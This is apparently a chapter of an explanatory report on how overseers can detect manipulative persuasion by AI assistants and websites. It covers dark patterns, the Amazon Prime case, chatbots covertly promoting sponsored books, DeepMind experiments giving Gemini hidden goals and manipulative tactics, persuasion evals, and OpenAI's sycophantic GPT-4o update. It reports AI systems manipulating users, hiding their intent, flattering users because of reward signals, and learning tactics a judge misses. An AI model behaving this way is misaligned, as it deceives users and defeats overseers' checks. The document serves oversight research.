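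Such a base rate goes out of date quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which were thought to be the same size but differed in the later stages of their training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, which they estimate is more than a model would gain from a hundred times as much computing power in its initial training. Smaller models can change just as abruptly. Choosing the most persuasive of several candidate replies raised the effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

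Updating the base rate can hide real problems. The update that made GPT-4o more persuasive also lowered the share of its claims that were accurate by 12.5 points. An overseer still using the August figure in March would have seen an alarm that pointed to a real problem, while one who recalculated the base rate after each release would have accepted the less accurate model as normal. To avoid this, someone has to check what the comparison systems tell people before using their success rates as the standard.

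## Subscription designs that raise sign-ups: dark patterns and Amazon Prime

Manipulative design on subscription pages can more than double, and sometimes nearly quadruple, the number of people who sign up, whereas false claims added little in the experiments on political persuasion. The subscription results are the strongest case for treating a high success rate as a warning sign, but they also show how a company can miss the warning when it judges its sign-up rate against its own past figures.

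### Mild and aggressive dark patterns

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. A page may hide the "decline" link or make cancelling take far more steps than joining. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, reserve the term for designs whose makers knowingly confuse or manipulate users. This definition would exclude a page selected by software that tested thousands of layouts and kept the one that sold most, although the page could affect visitors in the same way.

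Luguri and Strahilevitz ran a randomised experiment on a representative sample of American adults. During an online survey, participants learned that they were being signed up for an identity-theft protection plan, free for six months and then either $2.99 or $8.99 a month. They believed the offer was real. The three designs differed in what participants had to do to refuse it.

The neutral design had an "accept" button and a "decline" button. In the mild design, the buttons were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". Anyone who picked "Other options" had to select a statement that they did or did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason for refusing. The aggressive design added several pages about identity theft, each with a countdown of at least ten seconds. It ended by asking whether participants were sure they wanted to decline, with the answers "No, cancel"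 and "Yes". Someone in a hurry could easily press "No, cancel" to get rid of the offer and accept it by mistake.

| Design | Accepted the plan | Lift over neutral | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.3% | – | – |
| Mild | 25.8% | 14.5 points | 16.3% |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 30.6 points | 34.5% |

The mild design altered only two or three screens, yet its persuasion rate is close to the 15.6% achieved by canvassers who visited people at home to get them to vote. It worked especially well on people with less education, so the average rate understates its effect on them.

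The aggressive design made people angry, and more of them quit the survey partway through. The mild design caused no comparable backlash. A company that waits for complaints would notice only the aggressive one, so the mild one could go on making money for years.

A success-rate flag would catch both designs if the base rate came from the neutral page. With 1,000 visitors, the standard error of that page's 11.3% sign-up rate is about one percentage point, so even the mild design's 25.8% is more than 14 standard errors above it. A cautious overseer who set the threshold at three times the base rate, or 33.9%, would catch only the aggressive design, which customers would have complained about anyway. If the base rate came from competitors that already used mild dark patterns, 25.8% would look normal.

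The price made no detectable difference to people who faced dark patterns. In a second experiment, raising it from $8.99 to $38.99 a month had no clear effect either. This is a form of low-variance compliance, since people who are weighing an offer should accept it less often when it costs four times as much. An overseer could test for it by showing randomly chosen customers different prices. Similar sign-up rates would not prove manipulation, because a long free trial can make people ignore the later price even on a page without dark patterns.

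The second experiment also tested the techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing were the most effective. Loaded language and claims about what other people had chosen were moderately effective, but messages telling people to act now did not increase acceptance. If the same is true for kettles, an assistant that invents a shortage would be manipulating customers without selling more, and a flag for unusually high sales would not detect it.

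### How shoppers joined Amazon Prime

In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sued Amazon over Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and video streaming. The details below come mainly from the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023). The complaint is one side's account of a case that ended without a verdict, though it quotes many of Amazon's internal documents.

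Prime cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year and brought in $25 billion annually. Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by how many subscribers it had, and an accidental subscriber counted as much as a willing one. This gave the department much the same incentive as an AI system trained on completed sales.

Shoppers without Prime had to get past at least one offer to join before they could place an order. One full-page offer had a large orange button that read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing it started a free trial that became a paid subscription unless the shopper cancelled. The trial began even if the shopper then abandoned the order. To refuse, shoppers had to click a less conspicuous blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The monthly price and the automatic renewal appeared in small print at the bottom of the page.

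Another version put the offer among the delivery options and selected it in advance. A shopper who pressed "Continue" without changing the selection got free same-day delivery and also accepted a Prime trial. The order total on the last page left out the subscription's later cost. In one version for phones, shoppers who noticed the trial at that stage had to open a menu and change the quantity of Prime subscriptions from 1 to 0 to remove it.

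Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks, while cancelling on a computer took at least six, across four pages with fifteen options. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War, and used it from 2016 until about April 2023. Clicking "End Membership" only started the process. The following pages showed subscribers their benefits and offered discounts, reminders and a way to pause the subscription. The last page had five buttons, and only the one at the bottom ended the membership immediately. Amazon measured Iliad's success by how many cancellations it prevented.

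### Four attempts at a clearer page

Staff at Amazon knew that some people were subscribing by accident. When the company surveyed customers who had cancelled between November 2018 and February 2019, some gave the reason "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime". In September 2020 Amazon estimated how many current subscribers were "unaware" that they had Prime. The public version of the complaint blacks out both that estimate and the figure for customers who gave that reason in the survey. In a draft memo later in 2020, designers and researchers described techniques "designed to mislead or trick users".

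According to the FTC, Amazon tried clearer sign-up pages in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021, and each time subscriptions fell and managers ordered the changes undone. The complaint's public text does not show how far subscriptions fell. According to one memo, such projects were a low priority because clarity would "right size" the membership to "intentional and genuine members". When the FTC released the amended complaint, it cited another memo that rejected "clarifying" the process because of the "shock" to business performance.

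Russell Grandinetti, the senior executive in charge of Prime, told staff to improve the pages only "while not hurting signups", according to the passage quoted in Value Added Resource's *FTC Takes Aim At Amazon Prime Subscription & Cancellation Practices*. That condition rules out the most important changes. An unclear element that produces many accidental subscriptions stays because removing it would hurt sign-ups. The sales pitches in El and Zou's experiment went through the same kind of selection.

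An ordinary success-rate flag would probably never have triggered. Amazon's researchers had been studying mistaken sign-ups since 2016, so any base rate drawn from the following years would have included those sign-ups. The unusual results were the drops in sign-ups when the pages became clearer, and managers treated those drops as the problem.

### The 2025 settlement

On 17 September 2025 the court found that Amazon had violated the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a federal law on online subscriptions, by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing all the important terms of Prime. The final order, reproduced in OpenClassActions' *Amazon FTC Settlement Information*, records that finding. A jury trial on the remaining claims began on 22 September, and the parties settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation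 Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or obstacles to cancelling had affected 35 million people, so the refunds average about $43 per person, slightly less than three monthly fees. The 35 million includes people who joined on purpose and struggled to cancel, so it isn't a count of accidental sign-ups.

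The settlement also requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime and to prominently disclose the price and automatic renewal during sign-up. People must be able to cancel easily, by the same method they used to join. PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations* quotes a company spokesman as saying that Amazon and its executives had "always followed the law".

### Telling wanted subscriptions from unwanted ones

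The obvious measure is the reversal rate, the share of successes that people later undo, here by cancelling or asking for a refund. At Amazon this rate would have been too low, because people who don't know they have a subscription won't cancel it, and Iliad, the cancellation process, stopped some of those who tried. When Amazon studied customers who had called to say they never meant to join, it grouped them by how many monthly charges had passed before they called, from one to twelve. A reversal rate measured after the first month would have missed many of them. Amazon controlled both sign-up and cancellation, so it could raise its success rate and lower its reversal rate at the same time.

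Low usage is harder to explain without manipulation. Amazon knew how many people had started to cancel Prime in 2020, failed to finish, and then used no Prime services for the next thirty days. Few of them can have decided that Prime was worth keeping. The settlement also relies on usage, giving automatic refunds of up to $51 to people who joined through the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any twelve-month period.

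But a company can also influence usage. The FTC alleges that Amazon responded to accidental sign-ups partly by encouraging those subscribers to use the benefits they were paying for. Subscribers whose parcels arrive sooner also count as users, even if they never chose to use Prime.

Neil Lindsay, the executive then responsible for Prime, reportedly told designers that people who joined unknowingly would see what a great programme it was and stay. People can indeed come to welcome a subscription they started by accident. Amazon could have tested whether this was common by making accidental subscribers a clear offer to continue before their first payment and seeing how many accepted.

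The best measurement compares people assigned at random to the existing page and to a clear one. Suppose 10,000 shoppers see each version. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Existing page | Clear page | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined Prime | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Joined and used it within two months | 700 | 690 | 10 |

The existing page produced 200 more subscriptions than the clear page, but only ten more people who used Prime. If the other 1,000 subscribers would have behaved the same way with either page, about 5% of the extra subscriptions were used. Usage rates for all subscribers would hide most of this problem, because they were 58% for the existing page and 69% for the clear one. An overseer could easily mistake that gap for a difference in the kinds of customers who joined.

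The comparison can also mislead, because a clear page might put off a few people who would have been happy with Prime, for instance by listing so many terms that they give up reading. An overseer should therefore ask a sample from both groups whether they know they have a subscription and what it costs. Asking them is more direct than measuring usage, and it includes people who would never complain.

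### Chatbots that steer shoppers

Unlike a web page, which shows every visitor much the same text, a chatbot can adapt its case to each person. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) warned that shoppers might be unable to tell genuine information from subtle steering. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this on 2,012 frequent readers of e-books in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*.

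Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading AI models. The software randomly marked one in five displayed books as sponsored. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let participants decide again.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the reveal |
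|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

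(The detection score is the average share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.)

Because the sponsors were chosen at random, sponsored books were on average no better suited to readers than the others. Advice that ignored sponsorship should therefore have led people to them about 20% of the time, which gives a clear base rate. Better matching can't explain the 61.2% rate, which is about 20 standard errors above that base rate. Even the rate in the concealed version is about 10 standard errors above it. A real shop doesn't choose its sponsors at random, but it can create a similar comparison if it withholds sponsorship information from the assistant in a random share of conversations.

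However, the flag has to measure the right outcome. In each of the five groups, between 30.3% and 38.7% of participants kept their book instead of taking the dollar, with no significant differences between groups. An overseer who watched only total sales would have seen nothing unusual, even though the share of people choosing sponsored books nearly tripled.

The chatbot told to hide its intentions is more worrying for overseers, because only 14.6% of its users noticed any bias, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot persuaded without such instructions. It was also less successful, so a flag set at twice the search page's rate, or 44.8%, would miss it but catch the chatbot that labelled its sponsored books. A high success rate in this experiment indicated strong promotion but did not identify the most covert chatbot.

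The chatbots' persuasion rarely depended on lying. Salvi and colleagues found that when the chatbot was persuading without labels or concealment, outright fabrication was only about three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. Much more often, the chatbot added warnings and caveats to unsponsored books or described them flatly. These two habits were the strongest predictors of whether people chose a sponsored book, though the models determined when to use them, so the link may not be causal. A fact-checker would miss both habits, but comparing how the assistant describes sponsored and unsponsored products would reveal them, because descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer, and still 29 words longer in the concealed version.

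Whether all of this was manipulation is debatable. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the chatbots produced genuine conviction, because people they had persuaded were as likely to keep their books as anyone else. This evidence is fairly weak, because all the books matched the reader's request to some degree, so losing the best one may not have mattered much, and about two-thirds of participants preferred the dollar anyway. After the reveal, the share of participants keeping their book fell by five points, which means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. But the share fell by 3.2 points even with the chatbot that described every book neutrally, so only about two points can be attributed to the persuasion.

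Labels didn't solve the problem either. The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 points lower with labels, a difference that could have been due to chance, and the detection score stayed low even though the labels were always visible. People may have understood that "Sponsored" described the book without connecting it to the advice.

Brian Jay Tang and Kang Shin at the University of Michigan studied advertising in ordinary chatbot answers, where people may not be shopping. Their team gave 179 participants a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Tang and Shin (2026) report in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that participants struggled to spot the ads, and many said afterwards that the AI had influenced their decisions. Participants rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly before they learned about the ads, but then called the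 practice manipulative.

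## Experiments comparing manipulative and open persuasion by AI

In the bookshop experiment, the chatbot that hid its sales pitch sold fewer sponsored books than the one that did not try to hide it. Larger experiments on policy, money and health have also found that manipulation often adds little to an AI's success rate. Extra manipulative tactics made no clear difference on most measures, and eight weeks of covert argument changed far fewer minds than one open conversation. A smaller experiment found that manipulative assistants had a large effect, but it compared assistants with different goals.

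### One model with two sets of instructions

The most direct comparison comes from Google DeepMind, where Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, personal finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India). The studies used Gemini 3 Pro and had 10,101 participants in total.

Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. They might say how far they supported a policy, how they would split $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

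- Gemini had a covert goal, such as turning the participant against the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- Gemini had a covert goal but no instructions about tactics, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
- There was no AI. Participants read six cards that together favoured one side.

Conversations with Gemini lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. One was to sign a petition or ask to see an adviser. The other was to give up part of a small bonus to donate to a campaign, invest in their chosen funds or try a supplement. The campaigns, funds and supplements were all invented.

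These answers and choices measured efficacy. To measure propensity, a second language model checked all of Gemini's responses in the policy studies for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging another group, casting doubt on the person's sources of information, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal.

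Gemini sometimes used these tactics without being asked, so the experiment compares frequent manipulation with occasional manipulation. The model hid its goal in both cases, and the experiment did not test an AI that openly said what it was arguing for.

### Three times the tactics, similar success

The table shows the share of participants who responded to the AI or the cards as intended, calculated from the study's combined raw counts for all three countries. "View strengthened" covers people who began neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the other side.

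| Outcome | Told to use manipulative tactics | Covert goal only | Cards, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: view strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
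| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In the policy studies, Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when instructed to, but none of the outcomes differed significantly between the two AI conditions. The tactics may still have helped. Among people who began on the other side, the more manipulative version was ahead by about 3.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly six points, so the data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to a nine-point advantage.

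The instructed version did better on some measures elsewhere. In finance it was more likely to strengthen a preference people already had, and in health it changed more people's minds, by 14 points. The health result is hard to interpret because Gemini without instructions about tactics did worse than the cards at strengthening views. Participants found Gemini less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on health topics may have made the conversation duller. Participants in the health studies also rated the instructed version as more knowledgeable and more helpful, so its advantage may have come from livelier conversation instead of manipulation. The researchers could not check whether it did, because they counted tactics only in the policy studies, where they had validated the judge.

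Not all the tactics were associated with success, either. People were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action Gemini was promoting in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on their sources of information. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran, and these results are only correlations. Gemini may, for example, have used guilt mainly with people who were already refusing. But if guilt does put people off, an assistant that relies on it will have a low success rate, and checking for unusually high rates will not detect it.

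### A base rate for each subject and country

An overseer might try to tell the two versions apart by the share of a policy's opponents each one wins over. Even if the true gap is 3.5 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 3,200 such conversations with each version. The overseer would also need to know what rate to expect from the less manipulative version.

Honest assistants will also differ from each other in their success rates. In a hypothetical example, their true rates typically vary by five points around the average, manipulative assistants' rates vary as much around an average 3.5 points higher, and the overseer measures each assistant on 500 conversations. A threshold halfway between the averages would flag about 62% of the manipulative assistants and 38% of the honest ones, giving a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. If 2% of all assistants were manipulative,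 a flagged assistant would have a little over a 3% chance of being manipulative.

The subject of the conversation affected the success rate more than the tactics did. With only a covert goal, Gemini changed the minds of 62% of opponents in finance and 41% in health. A 60% threshold for all subjects would flag this version in finance but miss the more manipulative version in health.

Every outcome in every subject also differed between at least two of the three countries, and most of the clear differences were between India and the other two. In health and policy, Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen their views but more likely to act, for instance by signing or paying. An overseer could therefore find Gemini either unusually persuasive or unusually unpersuasive in India, depending on the measure.

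The two versions are much easier to tell apart by counting tactics. If an overseer read one response from each of 200 policy conversations, about 61 would contain a tactic if the instructed version wrote them, and about 18 if the other version did. That gap would very rarely disappear by chance. This assumes the overseer recognises the tactics, which is difficult.

In the policy studies, participants rated the two versions similarly, so their ratings were little help in identifying the more manipulative one. They gave the versions 4.24 and 4.25 out of 5 for helpfulness. For balance, they gave the more manipulative version 3.50 and the other 3.70.

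### Assistants with a harmful goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger differences. Its 233 participants faced hypothetical decisions about either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For a purchase, the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but continuing fees.

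Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and had access to the participant's personality scores. The neutral assistant tried to help the user. A manipulative assistant had a hidden target option and was told it would earn 100 points for steering the user to it, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. Another version had the same hidden target plus a list of psychological tactics from the research literature.

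| Result | Neutral assistant | Hidden harmful target | Hidden target and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the top row. The effect sizes in its results section match the figures shown here.)

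The manipulative assistants did far more harm than the neutral one, but they were also the only ones promoting harmful products, such as an overpriced fitness tracker. The experiment shows what happens when an assistant's goal conflicts with the user's, but it can't show whether manipulation works better than open argument for the same product, because no assistant argued openly for a harmful product.

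The two manipulative assistants had the same goal, and giving one of them a list of tactics did not increase the number of harmful choices. This fits the policy results from DeepMind. The list may have made the manipulation more obvious. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% without the list, but the groups were small, so these percentages represent only about eleven and five people. Most participants still called the manipulative assistants helpful.

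An overseer of a real assistant often doesn't know which option is best for the user and sees only whether the user followed the recommendation. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested a case in which the best option was certain. People chose between two funds that tracked the same index, with fees set so that one always paid out more. A chatbot promoted one fund, picked at random. The share of people choosing the better fund rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 29.3 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

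The chatbot therefore made investors much more likely to choose whichever fund it promoted. Telling them that it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no detectable difference. A warning set to trigger at a 20-point increase would flag the good advice as well as the bad. To tell the two apart, the overseer would have to compare the funds' fees, which requires no data on persuasion.

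### Eight weeks of covert argument

The experiments so far put people in a conversation about the subject the AI was meant to influence, but in ordinary use an assistant with a covert goal has to wait for a suitable moment to pursue it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot app and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to three groups.

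Over the next eight weeks, the assistant covertly argued against 1,422 people's views on a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. If a conversation touched on something like jobs or taxes, the assistant could add one or two sentences about the policy, at most once per conversation. The other participants used an unmodified assistant. The researchers assigned 632 of them to have a single conversation, as part of a survey at the end, with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. About four in five of the 632 answered that survey.

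The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. One open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which could have been chance. A more sensitive three-question scale did detect a small effect from the covert argument, 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the open conversation.

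One reason was that the assistant seldom made the covert argument. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention of it. Velez and colleagues had tried to create more openings by adding an economic news story and suggested questions about money to everyone's app. Among people who saw the argument, they estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

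People in the open conversation got a longer case, had to pay attention to it, and gave their opinion straight afterwards, so the gap between 1 and 21 points isn't evidence that secrecy itself weakens an argument. A company willing to take more risks might achieve more with covert argument by having its assistant raise the subject more often or training the model to be more persuasive. But the researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, so covert argument might achieve even less on a more divisive issue.

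### Small effects on many people

An overseer who flags any assistant that shifts opinion by more than five points would catch the open conversation but miss the covert campaign. Lowering the threshold to one point would not help much, because reliably detecting a shift that small would take around 37,000 people, split between the covert assistant and an unmodified one, based on the experiment's margin of error.

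The smaller effect can still do more damage if it reaches more people. An assistant that shifts 1% of ten million users changes 100,000 votes, while an open conversation that shifts 21% of 5,000 people changes about 1,000. Velez and colleagues note that effects of this size could matter in a close election. An overseer should consider how many people an assistant reaches as well as how strongly it affects each one.

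Usage records would not have exposed the campaign either, because people with the covert assistant sent about as many messages as the others. They also trusted the app about as much. They were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them or felt biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but each of these differences was less than 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

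The assistant's replies are a better place to look. At a rate of 3.4%, about 34 of 1,000 randomly sampled conversations would mention basic income. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could repeatedly send chatbots the same prompts and watch for answers that become more political. This works even when auditors don't know in advance which subject a company might push.

### Counting attempts instead of successes

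The AI safety research group FAR.AI has built a test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, that measures attempts to persuade whether or not they succeed. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines an attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions.

One argument for counting an AI's attempts at persuasion, rather than its successes, is that an attempt that fails on one person may succeed on someone more vulnerable. Another is that success is difficult to test on the most dangerous topics. Researchers can't ethically try to persuade real people to join a terrorist group, and simulated people are poor substitutes because nobody knows whether they change their minds as humans do. Counting attempts requires only the model's output.

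The test covers 600 statements, from "Cake is better than pie for celebrations" to calls for kidnapping and murder. The researchers instruct a model to argue for a statement, and a second model plays a user who disagrees with it. A third model judges whether each of the first model's messages tried to persuade the user. Most runs last three rounds.

Every model tried to persuade on harmless subjects. On the 100 most clearly harmful statements, GPT-4o tried to persuade 59 times, although it refused every time a user asked for direct help with the same acts, so a test that only checked for refusals would have missed this. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models almost never complied on extreme subjects, while Gemini 3 Pro, the model in DeepMind's studies, complied with almost any request.

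A sales assistant's job is to persuade, so nearly every conversation would contain an attempt, and counting attempts would flag honest and manipulative assistants alike. The kettle shop would have to count manipulative tactics instead, as DeepMind did.

The FAR.AI test also tells the model to persuade, whereas an overseer usually wants to know what an assistant does unasked. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) removed that instruction from the test, and a small Qwen model then made no attempts to persuade on the clearly harmful statements. Its overall rate of attempts hardly changed when the researchers altered its internal activity to make it behave in an "evil" or flattering way. This is mildly reassuring, but the result comes from one small model with no goal of its own. In DeepMind's studies, a covert goal was enough to produce manipulative tactics in 8.8% of responses.

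### What the judge can miss

Counts of persuasion attempts or tactics depend on how accurately the judge identifies them. In FAR.AI's test, the judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 84% of messages, and on 77% for the clearly harmful subjects. The reviewers sometimes disagreed among themselves, and Kowal and colleagues think people may be inconsistent in judging indirect attempts. The judge also had trouble grading strength. When models wrote at one of three levels of persuasiveness, it identified the right level only 58% of the time for GPT-4o's messages and 44% for a small Llama model's, so the test records only whether an attempt occurred.

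Manipulative tactics are harder to recognise than persuasion in general. DeepMind's judge was right on 94.8% of clear examples, but it agreed with human reviewers on only 57.3% of difficult examples, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The human reviewers may have been wrong in some of these disagreements, because a small check found that experts agreed slightly more with the judge than with ordinary reviewers. But the experts' agreement with the judge was still only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

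The judge's errors matter less when an overseer compares two versions of the same assistant, provided the judge misses the same share of tactics in both. That condition fails if the new version manipulates differently. For example, the bookshop chatbots mostly steered readers by describing unsponsored books flatly or adding warnings to them, and neither method is among DeepMind's eight tactics. A truthful sentence in favour of basic income isn't among them either, and it becomes suspicious only when an assistant keeps adding similar sentences to unrelated conversations. A judge that reads one message at a time can't detect that pattern.

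Training can make manipulation harder to detect. If a developer penalises an assistant for every manipulative tactic the judge finds, the assistant may learn to be honest or may learn tactics the judge does not recognise. The number of tactics found falls in both cases. To tell them apart, the overseer needs a second judge that the developer did not use in training, or people who read a random sample of conversations without a fixed list of tactics.

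## The ChatGPT update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that users had liked in tests. The company withdrew it within days because the new version flattered people and encouraged their bad ideas. Nobody had told the model to flatter. High approval ratings, which normally count as evidence of good service, were probably part of the cause of the flattery.

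Researchers call this fault sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to tell people what they want to hear. It can amount to manipulation, because praise unrelated to an idea's quality gives a person no reason to believe in the idea and may stop them from thinking it through. User approval was one of the things OpenAI rewarded in training and measured before launch, so it played much the same role as sales do for the kettle shop. But a thumbs-up isn't quite a success in the sense used so far, since a user can like an answer without acting on it.

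### Ratings as a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, is the fullest account of the update. At the time, ChatGPT ran on a model called GPT-4o. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and their relative weights determine what the model learns.

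The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

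In an invented example, a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.6 on predicted user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. If approval counts half as much as the main signal, the frank answer has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.1. If approval counts twice as much, the flattering answer has the higher total, 2.3 to 2.1, and the model learns to flatter even though users' tastes and the main signal are unchanged.

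The software developer Simon Willison reproduced an absurd exchange in which the model called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius. OpenAI described more worrying behaviour, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

### Good test results and a few uneasy testers

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of checks:

- Fixed sets of test questions measured its ability in areas such as maths, coding and conversation.
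- Safety tests looked mainly at what malicious users could do with it, and at its answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- Experienced staff chatted with it to judge how it behaved, which the company calls a "vibe check".
- An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for other versions.

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. Results on the test questions were generally good, and the A/B test seemed to show that users liked the model, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions, despite the good results. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

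The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI has published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell whether the update's approval was anomalously high or only a little better than its predecessor's, or whether it would have triggered a success-rate flag. They know only that the test favoured a model that the company soon judged unfit for use. More detail may emerge, because in June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general demanded records from OpenAI on sycophancy and how it keeps users engaged, as eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports.

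### Version HH

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many candidates for the April update and narrowed them to a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

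Choosing a winner this way can favour flattery even if user ratings play no part in the training. If one of five equally capable candidates flatters more than the others, and users like flattery, that candidate is the most likely to win. El and Zou's sales pitches went through a similar selection.

The newspaper's account of the vibe check is also more specific than OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had identified the specific problem before the launch.

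ChatGPT's most vocal users complained as soon as HH was public. The A/B test may have missed this because flattery that is pleasant in one answer becomes grating after dozens. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The complaints may also have come from an unrepresentative minority, since users who enjoyed the praise had little reason to complain.

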